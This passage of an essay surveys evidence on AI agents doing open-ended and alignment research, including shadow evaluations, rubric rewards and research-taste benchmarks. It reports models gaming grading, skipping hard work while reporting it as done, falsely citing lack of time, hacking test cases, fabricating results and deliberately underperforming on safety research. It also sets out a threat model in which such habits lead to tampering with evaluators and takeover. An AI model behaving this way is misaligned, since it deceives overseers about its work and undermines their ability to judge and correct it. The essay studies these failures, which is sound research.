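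### Designing tests and judging arguments

Some newer records come closer to alignment research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. On its original plot, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with evidence on the skills that AI research needs.

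The update included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

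This is the most direct evidence so far on the second of the four alignment tasks, since an honesty test is an evaluation of AI. It fits the pattern from Anthropic's trials, where agents were very good at raising a benchmark score once people had built the benchmark. But a count of useful designs doesn't show how close the others came to being useful. An evaluation can be useless because it measures the wrong thing or because it repeats one that METR already has, and the first fault would be much more worrying in an automated alignment researcher.

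The result on philosophical arguments is relevant to Carlsmith's conceptual research, though it concerns how well models judge arguments rather than how well they write them. If models judge arguments worse than people do, developers can't yet rely on another model to check conceptual research.

### Two research questions and six days

Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more open-ended tasks, had helped run a more detailed trial that summer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of what an agent would do with a whole research question. The test used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got each paper's central question, without the paper. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for running experiments. The researchers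 who had written the papers then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

One of the questions was close to alignment research. It was about how a language model's personas, the characters it can take on, are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

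The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent found the fault and fixed it. Before the trial, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration, but after five hours it had tried the first of its three methods, seen some positive results, and dropped the other two. Much later, it tested a rival method and found that its own headline claim was wrong.

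The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's original authors, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake could make a safety assessment dangerous, because an agent that looked for a hidden objective in six ways and found nothing could report that the model had none.

An AI reviewer had caught the error, pointing out that failures with six hand-designed measures don't establish the general claim. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they didn't change the design. They seem to have treated the fatal objections like the minor ones. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool,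 which had recommended accepting early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reviewers like these could provide a training signal for research. This would matter a great deal if it worked, but the trial can't show that it would, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to read anything into the difference between a score of 1 and a 2. But some of the faults don't depend on the graders' preferences. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, a fault that a program could have caught and that would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. So the agents' weaknesses were not limited to fuzzy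 tasks, and some of them look more like losing track of instructions over a long job.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, running in OpenAI's software for it, and saw nearly all the same failures. Opus 4.8, the model in the original experiment, was also the one that did so well in Anthropic's trial on ten alignment failures, published the same month. The main difference between the two studies was that one set of agents had a leaderboard and the other had a question to answer.

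### When the agent chooses the question

The agents in the shadow evaluations at least started from questions that good researchers had thought worth asking. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own questions and wrote papers on them. Two other AI models reviewed five of the papers, twice each, which gives 20 reviews in all. These are their average scores out of 5:

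| Quality | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Interest of the research question | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Clarity | 2.3 | 2.0 |

In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the paper's main answer was partly predictable from the study's setup. Like human researchers under pressure to publish, the system seems to have chosen questions it could answer correctly, even though people would learn less from the answers.

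No people took part in this review, so it is weak evidence of the papers' quality. One model gave one of the papers 6 out of 10 and asked for minor revisions, while the other gave it 4 out of 10 and recommended rejection or major revisions. The models agreed much more about which qualities were strong and which were weak. Both rated correctness highest, and of the qualities in the table, it comes closest to having an answer someone can check.

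### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their evidence on open-ended tasks is the shadow evaluations, in which all three took part.

Those evaluations show a gap but not whether it is growing, because they cover only a few models at one time. To show growth, someone would have to repeat them with later models and find that the grades rose more slowly than scores on checkable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat them. Newer models have since overtaken those in the original trial, so the next round should be informative.

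Someone who shares Amodei's view that skills spread from checkable tasks to other tasks would point to the freelance projects instead. Scores on the same freelance test have risen steeply across successive models. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the gap between the freelance and software engineering scores shrank from 38 points to 29.

That subtraction is less meaningful than it looks. A benchmark stops at 100%, so models that already do well on it have little room to improve, and they will seem to catch up on any test where they started badly. Mathematics itself has no such ceiling. The advance from competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis was enormous, but it adds nothing to an exam score. Nobody has a unit for comparing a model's progress in mathematics with its progress in freelance work. Each side can be right about its own evidence. Models are getting much better at open-ended work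 that a client can judge, but in mid-2026 they were still bad at open-ended research.

### Records from inside the companies

AI companies also measure how much research their agents do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the definition leaves out the part of research in dispute here. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

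OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November 2026, a follow-up subtitled "The jagged frontier", examined where the agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Code is supposed to be the domain where work can be checked, so having a check evidently isn't enough when the task is hard. Watching a training run may also be easy for reasons that have little to do with whether a program can grade it.

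Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal records with forecasts based on benchmarks. His measure is the length of task that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. He estimates this length from models' general benchmark scores, in the style of METR's plot, and his estimates are 33 times the length OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times Google's figure. He adds that this gap grew between June and October.

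This is the best support for a growing gap, but the gap is between benchmarks and everyday research, which includes plenty of coding. The choice of tasks may also explain part of the gap. Researchers decide what to hand to an agent, and OpenAI reports that they hand over increasingly complex work as the agents improve. If people always give agents jobs near the limit of their ability, the success rate will rise slowly even when the agents improve quickly.

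In an outside assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

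The doubling of progress was measured on an index that combines benchmark scores, so it reflects how fast researchers and agents together can raise scores. It suggests that research taste isn't yet holding back all progress, but it doesn't show that agents have taken over the decisions about what to try. It is even weaker evidence about alignment research, where scores can rise while a method doesn't work.

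METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for the estimate, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Combining it is itself a fuzzy task, and outsiders can't check how well METR did it.

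### What Claude does at Anthropic

Leike's account of how much alignment work Claude had taken over by January 2026 is another record from inside a company, written by someone who knows the work well but whose employer makes the tool. *Alignment is not solved* reports that the first model to pass the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also tended to hack test cases. The model's ability to suggest good experiments in an interview was evidently a poor guide to how it would behave when it had to carry one out.

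Leike also guesses at why his team made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Reasoning may not help with the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels, meaning trustworthy answers to compare with. Deciding which of two stories is funnier might be an example. Thinking about it for an hour is unlikely to change the answer, so a method that works by improving a model's reasoning would not improve its answers.

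If he is right, the lack of progress reflects the available tasks more than the models. Judging whether a model is scheming surely does benefit from careful reasoning, but nobody has labels for that task, so developers can't measure progress on it. The team may have been able to measure progress only on the wrong tasks.

### Overselling and unfinished work

Leike was much more positive about the models' conduct. He wrote that, on Anthropic's automated audits, each new model in the second half of 2025 was clearly better aligned than the last, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the best yet. Three months later, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, "pretty misaligned", based on his own experience with them.

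Greenblatt complains that the models do part of a large job and present it as the whole. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a known paper and try some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so in its report. It tended to skip whatever was hardest to get right and hardest for a program to check. The report would then list everything the model had done, sometimes with check marks, which made the job look finished. When an AI reviewer pointed out a gap, the model might call it a known limitation, leave it for future work, or falsely claim that it didn't have enough time.

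He saw this mostly on work that was large, difficult and hard to check. On conceptual questions and writing, where programs are no help, the models often seemed to barely try. Overall, it seemed to him that AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it.

Leike and Greenblatt can both be right, because they examined different kinds of behavior. The audits put models in dramatic situations, such as an imminent shutdown. A model could pass every such audit and still claim to have finished a replication when it hadn't. In an automated alignment researcher, false claims like this may be a more urgent problem than misconduct in dramatic situations, because most of the job is reporting honestly on unfinished experiments.

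Greenblatt runs agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of what they can do. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this problem. He also found Opus 4.6 noticeably better than Opus 4.5. In April 2026, he gave a roughly 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own. But he thought it very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

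Later evidence is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with exciting claims and dropped them when the experiments contradicted them. This is nearly the opposite of what Greenblatt saw. The model was newer, and it knew that experts would grade its paper, which might have kept it honest.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports worse behavior. It tested nine agents on 15 open research problems and checked the resulting 135 papers for faults such as misreported comparisons and made-up results. Only 21 papers passed every integrity check, a strict standard because a single fault is enough to fail. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4, while the other six agents wrote none. Some of the worst faults were concentrated in a few models. Three open-weight models wrote 12 of the 15 papers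 that misreported how an existing method had performed.

In 128 of the 135 cases, the agent's required records were missing or inadequate. These records included a plan time-stamped before the experiments, logs of each training run, and an account of what the agent had tried. Carlsmith suggests that when work is hard to judge directly, we judge the process that produced it, which depends on such records. Without a plan written in advance, nobody can tell whether the agent predicted its result or chose the hypothesis afterwards.

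Anthropic now says that Fable 5.2 checks its own work on long jobs by building controls and flagging results that it can't reproduce. If so, that would answer much of Greenblatt's complaint. But he had found that Anthropic described earlier models more favorably than his experience with them justified. A fair test would be to give the new model the same kind of large, vaguely specified project and compare its report with what it did.

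### Learning to game the grading

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor incentives in training. Suppose a model does nine tenths of a job, and the last tenth is likely to go visibly wrong. If it attempts that part and fails, the grader sees the failure, but if it silently leaves the part out, a grader in a hurry may give full marks. Over many such jobs, training strengthens the habit of leaving things out. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, and Greenblatt doesn't think current models have such a plan.

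Christiano raised a similar worry in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He warned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*.

Greenblatt describes how exaggerated progress reports might lead to a takeover. A model that has learned to seek the appearance of success on one task might come to seek it over longer periods and on a larger scale. It could then have a reason to tamper with whatever people would later use to judge it, and a sufficiently capable model might do best by taking control of the judging altogether. The records of today's models are evidence only for the first step, that training on imperfect grades produces habits that carry over into use. Whether those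 habits will grow into lasting aims depends on how developers train much stronger models, and on whether they fix the grading or only the failures that customers notice.

### Inability or lack of effort

When a model does open-ended research poorly, it may be unable to do better or it may not have tried. Developers need a better model in the first case, but in the second they might get much better research from the one they have.

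The shadow evaluations don't settle whether the agents were lazy or didn't know what to try. Both agents finished with more than half of their money unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to explore for 48 hours before writing anything, but allowed a second AI agent to waive the rule. People who stopped work so early on a paper they knew was weak would look lazy. But Kirgis and colleagues also gave both agents an extra day, and it didn't rescue either paper. The personas agent spent nine hours of that day on a new method that failed decisively, which looks more like not knowing what to try.

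However, Greenblatt also noticed that when he asked a model whether it had followed all of its instructions, it usually answered at once that it hadn't. So the model could detect that the work was incomplete, even if nothing had prompted it to check before it reported success. A developer could automate this question, though a model trained to pass that check might learn to answer yes even when it hadn't followed the instructions.

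A model might also hold back on purpose, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research. The same model had by far the best record for integrity in *Into the Unknown*, so it is risky to infer from good conduct in research generally that a model will do its best on safety research. Holding back also complicates any comparison between checkable and open-ended work. A low score on a mathematics problem can come from lack of effort too, but developers can train the model on thousands of similar problems, where it has to show what it can do to earn the reward. On safety research that nobody can grade reliably, a model loses nothing by doing less than its best, and readers of its report may conclude that the problem was too hard.

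## Experiments in turning research quality into a score

If models learn slowly on open-ended research because nobody can grade it, developers could try to create a way to grade it. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests writing a rubric for an area of research, letting agents optimize against it, and revising it until it is hard to game. Other researchers score models on how well they predict results, or on how closely their choices match those made in finished projects.

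### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric splits the question of whether research is good into smaller questions that a model can answer with yes or no. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. They had a language model read thousands of published papers and extract from each a research goal and ten features that a good plan would need. One goal was to improve the documentation that AI models read when they use software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, that the method be fully automated and work with different models.

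During training, the model saw only the goal and wrote eight plans for it. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans. The copy could also see the rubric, which made grading easier than planning. A rubric item counted as satisfied only if that part of the plan also met seven general standards, such as being specific and overlooking no flaws. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words. Without the limit, plans had grown much longer, since a plan that mentions more things tends to satisfy more items.

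For each of 100 goals, three machine-learning experts then compared a plan the model wrote before training with one it wrote afterward. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and usually thought it sounder. But they also found the trained model's plans more complicated, and preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time.

This is the best evidence that a rubric can improve open-ended research, but nobody carried out the plans, and opinions of an idea can change once someone tries it. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes earlier work in which experts rated models' ideas as more novel than people's, but this advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

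The rubrics also favor the original researchers' approach. The tool documentation rubric included an item for trial-and-error exploration, which was not mentioned in the goal, so a plan with a better method could lose a point. The experts considered 84% of the rubric items necessary, so a good plan could omit about one in six.

For roughly the first 120 steps of training, the plans improved according to both the model's own grader and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4. After that, the first grader's scores kept rising, but Claude Sonnet 4's did not keep pace. The later plans contained superfluous details, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. A company training its best model would have no stronger model to grade the plans, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts instead. Frontier models are a poor substitute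 for experts on individual plans. The majority verdict of three frontier models scored 0.30 for agreement with the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How models game a rubric

A rubric score can rise even when the work hasn't improved, either because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by training a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. They used a weak grader in some runs and a strong one in others, and checked the grades against a panel of three frontier models.

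Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the credits the model had newly earned from the weak grader on medical questions. By the end, that share had risen to 65%. The weak grader would give credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for a point the answer never stated. With the strong grader, the share was only 15 to 21% and did not grow.

The rubrics were still flawed even with a better grader. When the panel compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts if it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% if it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and about 9% was on mistakes and other things to avoid.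 This imbalance is hard to correct because it is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer might mislead.

Several groups are working on defenses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give a grader known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. It measures success with a stronger model as judge and acknowledges that this judge is not ground truth. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts.

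Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that developers can check without a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned, and under the weak grader it stopped shrinking at about the time the real gains stopped. Developers can use this sign to decide when to stop training on a rubric, but not to check whether the rubric's criteria are the right ones.

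### A rubric for an honesty test

Consider a short rubric for proposals to test a model's honesty, and two invented proposals.

The first experiment uses records of real coding jobs in which some of the software's tests failed. The model has to report on the work to a manager who wants to release the software that day. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model whether the tests passed. They then repeat the exercise with a manager who has no deadline. The proposal doesn't specify the number of records or address whether the model might suspect it is being tested.

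The second proposal has a language model write 5,000 situations from one template. Each introduces a fictional company and offers the model being tested an obvious benefit for lying. The proposal includes the same checks as the first, describes the grading in full, and claims that the tested model will find the situations realistic.

In the formula Mahmoud and colleagues give, a grader adds the weights of the good features that are present and the bad features that are absent, then divides by the total weight, which is 16. Where an expert would disagree with a model that grades by the text alone, the expert's credit is in brackets.

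| Criterion | Weight | Real coding jobs | Template situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines a lie as contradicting what the model believes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Finds out separately what the model believes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the model a reason to lie | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeats the questions without that reason | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States the number of situations and how to grade answers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses situations that the model will not take for a test | 4 | 0 (4) | 4 (0) |
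| Counts refusals as honest answers | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 11 (15) | 16 (12) |

The model gives the template proposal 100% and the coding proposal 69%. If these were two attempts in a training group, the average would be about 84%, so training would make proposals like the template one more likely. The expert ranks them the other way, giving the coding proposal 94% and the template proposal 75%.

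Even 75% is too high. If a model recognizes every situation as a test, the careful definitions and controls don't help. A weighted total lets several small strengths offset a flaw that ruins the design. The researchers could give zero to any proposal that fails the sixth criterion, but then the score would depend almost entirely on the one judgement that the model grader got wrong.

The rubric is still useful because it breaks a vague problem into smaller ones, as Simon's architect does, and a model can handle most of them. An expert could also do better than guess at the sixth problem by running a draft and looking inside the model for signs that it suspects it is being tested, but someone would have to decide which signs to trust.

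### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can ask a model to predict the result of an experiment and then run it to check, rather than asking the model whether a proposal looks good. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave general-purpose models such as o3 pairs of research ideas and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They did no better than random guessing, even with a tool that retrieved papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on such comparisons could match or beat frontier models. It proposed using the trained models as reward models for research agents but did not test them in that role.

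In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what makes the predictions good. They collected 2,653 experiments on training and running models, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each unseen change would help. They scored how well its ranking of the changes matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across five research settings, the average score was 0.51 without earlier results and 0.77 when the model could read records of past experiments in the same setting. On a different group of tests, records from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

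In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the match only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it past records at low effort raised the match to 0.89. This suggests that part of what people call research taste is having seen many experiments succeed and fail. It also supports Leike's suggestion of training models on examples of good taste, at least where someone has recorded how the choices turned out.

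Models have also become good at choosing what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems, with a separate coding agent to run the experiments they asked for. It measures taste by the computing time needed to reach a given score, so a model that needs 20 hours where an expert needs 40 has twice the expert's taste. Compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost.

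These experiments all measured research taste against a score. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and Wang's team predicted quantities like accuracy and speed. A model with the same skills could probably predict which training method would raise a benchmark score for honesty, but those skills alone would not enable it to judge whether the benchmark measures honesty.

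Predictions are also easier to get right if the forecaster chooses the experiments. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers and had them propose 415 small follow-up experiments, each with a threshold that the result should pass. On one paper, four groups of agents tested the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three groups had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 25% of the thresholds in their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, partly because the two OpenAI models set stricter thresholds. But they also proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers considered non-obvious and more than a check of the paper. Rewarding a model for passing its own thresholds would push it towards easy ones, and rewarding accurate forecasts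 would push it towards experiments with obvious results.

### Scoring taste by opinion or citations

When no result is available, researchers can train or test models on other people's judgements of the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed only 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed on 68% of the judgements they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised agreement to 77%.

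The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and almost all the models were close to chance. With only 92 comparisons, each figure could be off by about 10 points. Still, the models did much worse here than on the problems with quick feedback, and this test is directly about choosing alignment research.

Baig and colleagues had to discard the cases on which researchers disagreed, because they needed labels they could trust. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it removes many of the decisions a research team would most want help with. A model with a perfect score would also have learned any mistake the researchers share.

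Citations offer far more data. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which of the two had more citations. On papers from 2025, which postdate its training data, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 72% before training. They then used it to train a second model to propose ideas. The first model compared every idea in a group with every other, and the reward was the share of comparisons an idea won, so an idea that won five of its seven comparisons earned 0.71.

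The second model's ideas won more comparisons than the untrained model's, but other models decided the winners, because unwritten papers have no citations to count. Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic, so a judge trained on them may mark down research on a danger because few people study it, which is the same reason it needs more research. *TastyBench*, which also tested models on how fast papers gain citations, suggests that citations may be a flawed proxy for taste.

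### Comparing a model with completed research

Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing models on projects that finished after the models' training data ended. Researchers can tell a model what was known when such a project began and compare its choices with what people did.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models anticipate the research ideas of whole fields. They gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and checked how many of the ideas in 2026 papers also appeared in the proposals. The 2026 papers matched one another only 11 to 14% of the time, depending on the field, and the models' average match rate was less than a fifth (18%) of that rate. The models often picked the same problems as people but seldom the same methods.

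Matching human ideas was a poor measure of quality, however. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave it by far the lowest ratings, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but scored 46.9, nearly as high as the human papers' 49.5.

Zhong and colleagues argue that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities, because reviewers rated them less likely to succeed than the matched ones. This is reasonable for AI proposals as a group. But reviewers rated the unmatched human papers slightly more likely to succeed than the matched ones, so the lack of a match does not in itself indicate a bad idea. In 86% of reviews of the AI proposals, the reviewer also correctly suspected that the proposal came from an AI, which may have affected the ratings. Four of the six models may have seen some 2026 papers in training,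 though this evidently did not help them much.

The essay *can frontier models autocomplete safety research* ran a smaller test on alignment research itself. It took four recent papers, left in the main finding and hid the other experiments. Seven models then had up to 64 guesses each at what the researchers had done next. A guess counted if it named the right experiment, even if it predicted the wrong result. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. Results varied more between papers than between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the stronger Fable 5 on all four papers.

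In the paper that the models found hardest, five of the seven hidden experiments were about one training technique, inoculation prompting. A good researcher could have gone in another direction, so missing them may be only weak evidence of poor taste. But even when the models were given one of these experiments as a hint, they mostly failed to find the rest.

A reader also noticed that the essay wrongly said two models had memorized a paper that came out after their training data ended. Both sides agreed that memorization probably did not explain the results. The reader was more worried about the small number of papers and about papers whose authors could reasonably have taken many different directions.

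It would be better to grade models against a project's conclusion than against its choices, because a model that proposes a different experiment may be right, while one that draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence is probably wrong. This would suit the overall safety assessment, which involves weighing evidence that others have gathered. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which would measure how well they combine evidence that is not independent. But the cases with a known outcome will mostly involve models too weak to hide much.

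### Trying many ideas and repeating the best

Leike suggested making up for poor taste by trying many ideas, which works only if some of the ideas are good and there is a way to identify them. Some of these experiments tested the first condition and found that more attempts by the same models mostly produced more of the same ideas. When Zhong and colleagues had two models write up to 17 times as many proposals, the match with human research soon levelled off far below the human level. In the test on alignment papers, raising the limit from 16 guesses to 64 increased the number of hidden experiments that the models together found from 25 to 27, out of 36.

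Whether models can find the best ideas depends on what they know about similar ones. When Wang's team used a model to choose three experiments out of sixteen, giving it past records reduced the average loss from missing the best one by 58%. Kanke's agents had no such records for their own new ideas. They picked the auditors' favorite experiment more often than random choice would have, but Kanke found no evidence that their pick was better than the first experiment they had written down.

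How much repeating experiments helps depends on how many of the false findings are due to luck. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas. Ten really work, 20 only seem to work because of a flaw in the test, and the other 970 do nothing but have a 5% chance of passing each time. (These numbers are invented.)

| Times each idea must pass | Ideas that work | Ideas that exploit the flaw | Lucky ideas | Share that work |
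|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 48.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2.4 | 31% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 33% |

The first repetition more than doubles the share of real findings. After that, two thirds of the remaining findings are there because of the flaw, and further repetitions will not remove them.

The errors that a repetition can catch depend on how much of the experiment changes. Kanke deleted each experiment's results and reran its evaluation on a fresh machine, which showed that the reported numbers were real. Because the rerun used the same code, it couldn't show that the code was right, so Kanke left that check to three AI auditors. Having another agent write new code from the description would expose many coding mistakes, but only a different test of the same claim can reveal that the original test measured the wrong thing. If one model does all of this, it may repeat its own mistake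 at every stage, and Pfau worries about such correlated errors. Replication by other models or by people would be a stronger check.

### How to validate a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all these scores. They distinguish the true task, which people care about, from the training proxy, an easier task that the model is trained on. A proxy is no better than the evaluations behind it. For example, a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns only about behavior in those tests. Similarly, a rubric is no better than its criteria and its grader, and a model trained on researchers' preferences can't learn from them what the researchers have all missed.

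They see two ways to validate a proxy. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict when skill at the proxy will carry over to the true task, so that nobody has to grade the true task itself. Researchers could study how the skills work inside the models, or try several proxies in the comparison on half-finished projects described earlier. If one kind of proxy reliably led to sound conclusions across many projects, researchers would have some reason to trust it on a new one, though less if the new project concerned a model unlike any before.

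The other is to get better at evaluating the true task, for example through scalable oversight, which uses methods such as debate to help people judge work they could not judge well alone. Developers would not need to use such a method on every example. Goel and colleagues had 6,872 machine-learning goals to train on, with eight plans for each. At 45 minutes for each pair of plans, one expert would need about 20,000 hours to compare them all. The final comparison took 225 hours. Developers can therefore train with a quick proxy and use a slow, careful evaluation to check a sample of the results. On a hard-to-supervise task, though, this check is only as good as the judgement experts can reach with the help available to them.

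## Experiments on how people judge research, with and without AI help

AI help with judging research is useful only if researchers judge better with it than without it. Some of the best measurements of unaided judgement come from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which has run two experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers.

### Two committees for one paper

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees in the 2014 experiment disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers. This matches the 77% agreement that Leike finds so high. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on about 35%. The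 23% figure also counts 118 papers as agreements although their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764, or 27%, compared with about 39% expected by chance.

In both years, each set of committees rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least about which papers were the best. In 2021, one set picked 29 papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A research team has to make this kind of choice when it picks its next project, because it can pursue only a few of its ideas.

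Hurried reviewing probably doesn't fully explain why reviewers disagree. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed on the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time.

For training a model, it matters whether such disagreements are random or hide a shared mistake. Cortes and Lawrence corrected the 2014 scores for strict and generous reviewers, and found that about half of the remaining variation was opinion particular to one reviewer, while the other half was common to all of them. Having more reviewers per paper would average out much of the individual opinion. They treat the common half as the paper's objective quality, but it would also include any mistake that every reviewer makes. They give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly, because both accept whichever papers have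 the most references.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with citations. They found no relation among the 414 accepted papers, although one would be harder to see there because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with better scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones. If alignment researchers are similar, they could throw out the worst of what agents produce but would struggle to find the best of the rest.

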